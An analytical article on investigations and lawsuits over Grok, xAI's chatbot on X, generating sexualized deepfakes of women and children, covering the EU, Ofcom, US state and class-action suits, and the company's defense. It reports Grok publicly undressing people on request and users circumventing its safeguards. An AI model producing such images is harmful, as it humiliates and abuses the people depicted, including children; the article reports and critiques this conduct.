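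On the first day of its investigation, the Commission said the risks "seem to have materialised", exposing EU citizens to "serious harm", according to the Law Society of Ireland's *X faces probe over Grok roll-out in EU* (2026). That is a strong statement so early on, but it isn't a legal finding. SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* explains that the suspected breaches concern the DSA's duties to assess, reduce and report on risks. The Commission therefore has to show that X failed to examine or control a foreseeable danger, but not that X wanted anyone to make these pictures.

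X's annual risk reports, which never mentioned Grok, could be important evidence on that point. heise online's *Sexual deepfakes from Grok on X* reports that the Commission could have ordered immediate measures in January but saw no need because X had repeatedly adjusted its filters. The results Reuters got the next month suggest this confidence was premature.

The case was still open when Vergnolle wrote about it on 3 December 2026. The €120 million fine X received a year earlier was for other breaches. An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in the same week as her article, and she asked whether Europe needed new rules or only vigorous enforcement of the ones it had. Her point about enforcement is persuasive, since ten months is a long time to investigate images that are, in many cases, obviously illegal. But the ban could still be useful, because it applies to the AI tool itself,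 whether or not a very large social network has built it in.

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened its own investigation earlier in January into undressed images of adults, which may count as intimate image abuse or pornography, and sexualized images of children. It does not seem to have announced a decision so far.

French prosecutors suspect that Musk encouraged the controversy to inflate X's value, according to the headline of a Le Monde article from March that Vergnolle cites. Musk did promote the trend, and on 6 January X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced that the network had just had its highest engagement ever. But Bier didn't mention the images, and the record could have had other causes. To prove their theory, prosecutors would need evidence of Musk's intentions, such as private messages.

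Other governments acted faster. Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans on Grok in January, before most of the formal investigations had properly begun.

### The American lawsuits

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in January, but the first states to sue were Virginia and Oregon, on 23 November. A proposed class action filed on 23 January accuses xAI of knowingly profiting from humiliating images, according to Bloomberg Law's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026). The city of Baltimore sued on 24 March. In September a survivor of child sexual abuse alleged that Grok had used photographs of her to generate new illegal images. By November xAI faced more than a dozen suits from individuals.

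Baltimore, Virginia and Oregon all rely on consumer-protection law. The City of Baltimore (2026) cites a local ordinance in its complaint, and Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the city objects to xAI promoting Grok as a safe assistant for everyday people. This approach lets the plaintiffs focus on comparing what the company told the public about its product with how the product behaved. Virginia and Oregon, for example, both challenge X's claim of "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation. But the companies may answer that a zero-tolerance policy is a promise to act against abuse, not a guarantee that none will occur.

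Virginia goes further, alleging that "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature". *Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX*, from the Virginia Attorney General's Office, also accuses the company of putting growth and engagement ahead of safety. To support this, the state cites the company's published system prompt, which told Grok to "assume good intent" and said that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean someone was underage.

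These lines come from xAI itself and are evidence of how it designed Grok. They also have an innocent explanation, because many people call adult women girls, and a chatbot that always took the word to mean children would refuse harmless requests. For sexual images, though, creating an illegal picture of a child is a far worse error than annoying a customer by refusing a legal picture of an adult. A cautious developer would have told Grok to refuse whenever the age was in doubt.

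Otherwise, the complaints appear to contain little internal evidence. Both draw heavily on investigative journalism, according to the Associated Press, and press coverage of them describes no leaked messages in which managers chose weak safeguards. The states may find such evidence if the cases go far enough for them to demand documents. They could start with the warnings from X's safety staff, which might show what managers knew before December 2025.

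Oregon's complaint, as Silverman reports, also cites an 88% rise in the monthly number of reports that X Corp. and xAI sent to NCMEC, the child-exploitation clearinghouse, from 116,850 in December 2025 to 220,234 in January 2026. The state treats this as a sign of weak safeguards, but reports also rise when a company looks harder for abuse. The complaint also makes a more troubling claim, that fewer than 10% of the reports xAI has submitted since the start of 2025 (under 13,500 of more than 135,000) were initially actionable, because the rest lacked information that investigators needed.

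### The company's defense

The company answered on the day of the state suits, in a statement that Silverman quotes. It called sexual content involving minors "abhorrent" and blamed people who had broken its terms of service and were "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". It said it had acted promptly after learning of the misuse, and that classifiers now screen every request before Grok makes an image and every image afterward.

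Checking both the request and the result is the right design for new images. But the company didn't say in its statement when it had introduced these checks or how often they fail. It also promised to refuse "explicit" images of real people, which is narrower than the January promise about revealing clothing.

Circumvention may explain many of the images people have made since January, but it is a poor explanation for those from the first nine days, when users openly asked @grok to undress people and the account publicly did so. X imposed its first limit eight days after Musk's bikini post, but about six months after a widely viewed post drew attention to Grok undressing women.

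The company has also sued at least two people in the United States whom it accuses of using Grok to make child sexual abuse material. Police have arrested several others, in some cases after reports from X, as Techdirt noted. People who deliberately make such images are responsible for them, and prosecuting them is justified. Whether the company should have released a tool that made the crime so easy is a separate question, and a court could hold both the user and the company liable.

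In Britain the company has argued instead that "obviously fictitious" AI-generated content cannot breach anyone's privacy. It was responding to a lawsuit by Jess Asato, a member of Parliament, who sued after Grok users generated sexualized images of her. The argument has some force for a crude cartoon, which reveals nothing true about the person, but it is much weaker for a realistic edit of a photograph. Viewers may believe such an image, and it can humiliate the person even if they don't.

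### What SpaceX told investors

SpaceX warned investors about the "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes before selling shares in June 2026. The warning was franker than the company's November statement because it attributed the danger partly to the company's own design, instead of blaming only abusers. But companies list almost every imaginable problem in such documents, partly to protect themselves if shareholders later sue. SpaceX also wrote the warning months after the scandal, so it can't show what xAI's managers understood when they opened image editing to everyone.

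In an October securities filing, SpaceX added that Virginia was considering legal action, according to *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026). Virginia is now asking for $2,500 for each willful violation and would have to prove the number of violations at trial. For 100,000 violations, the penalty would be $250 million, but it could be far smaller if the court counted misleading statements instead of images or affected users. Both states also want court orders against the practices they allege. Those orders might matter more to SpaceX than the money, because a judge could then oversee safeguards that Musk has so far been able to change as he liked.
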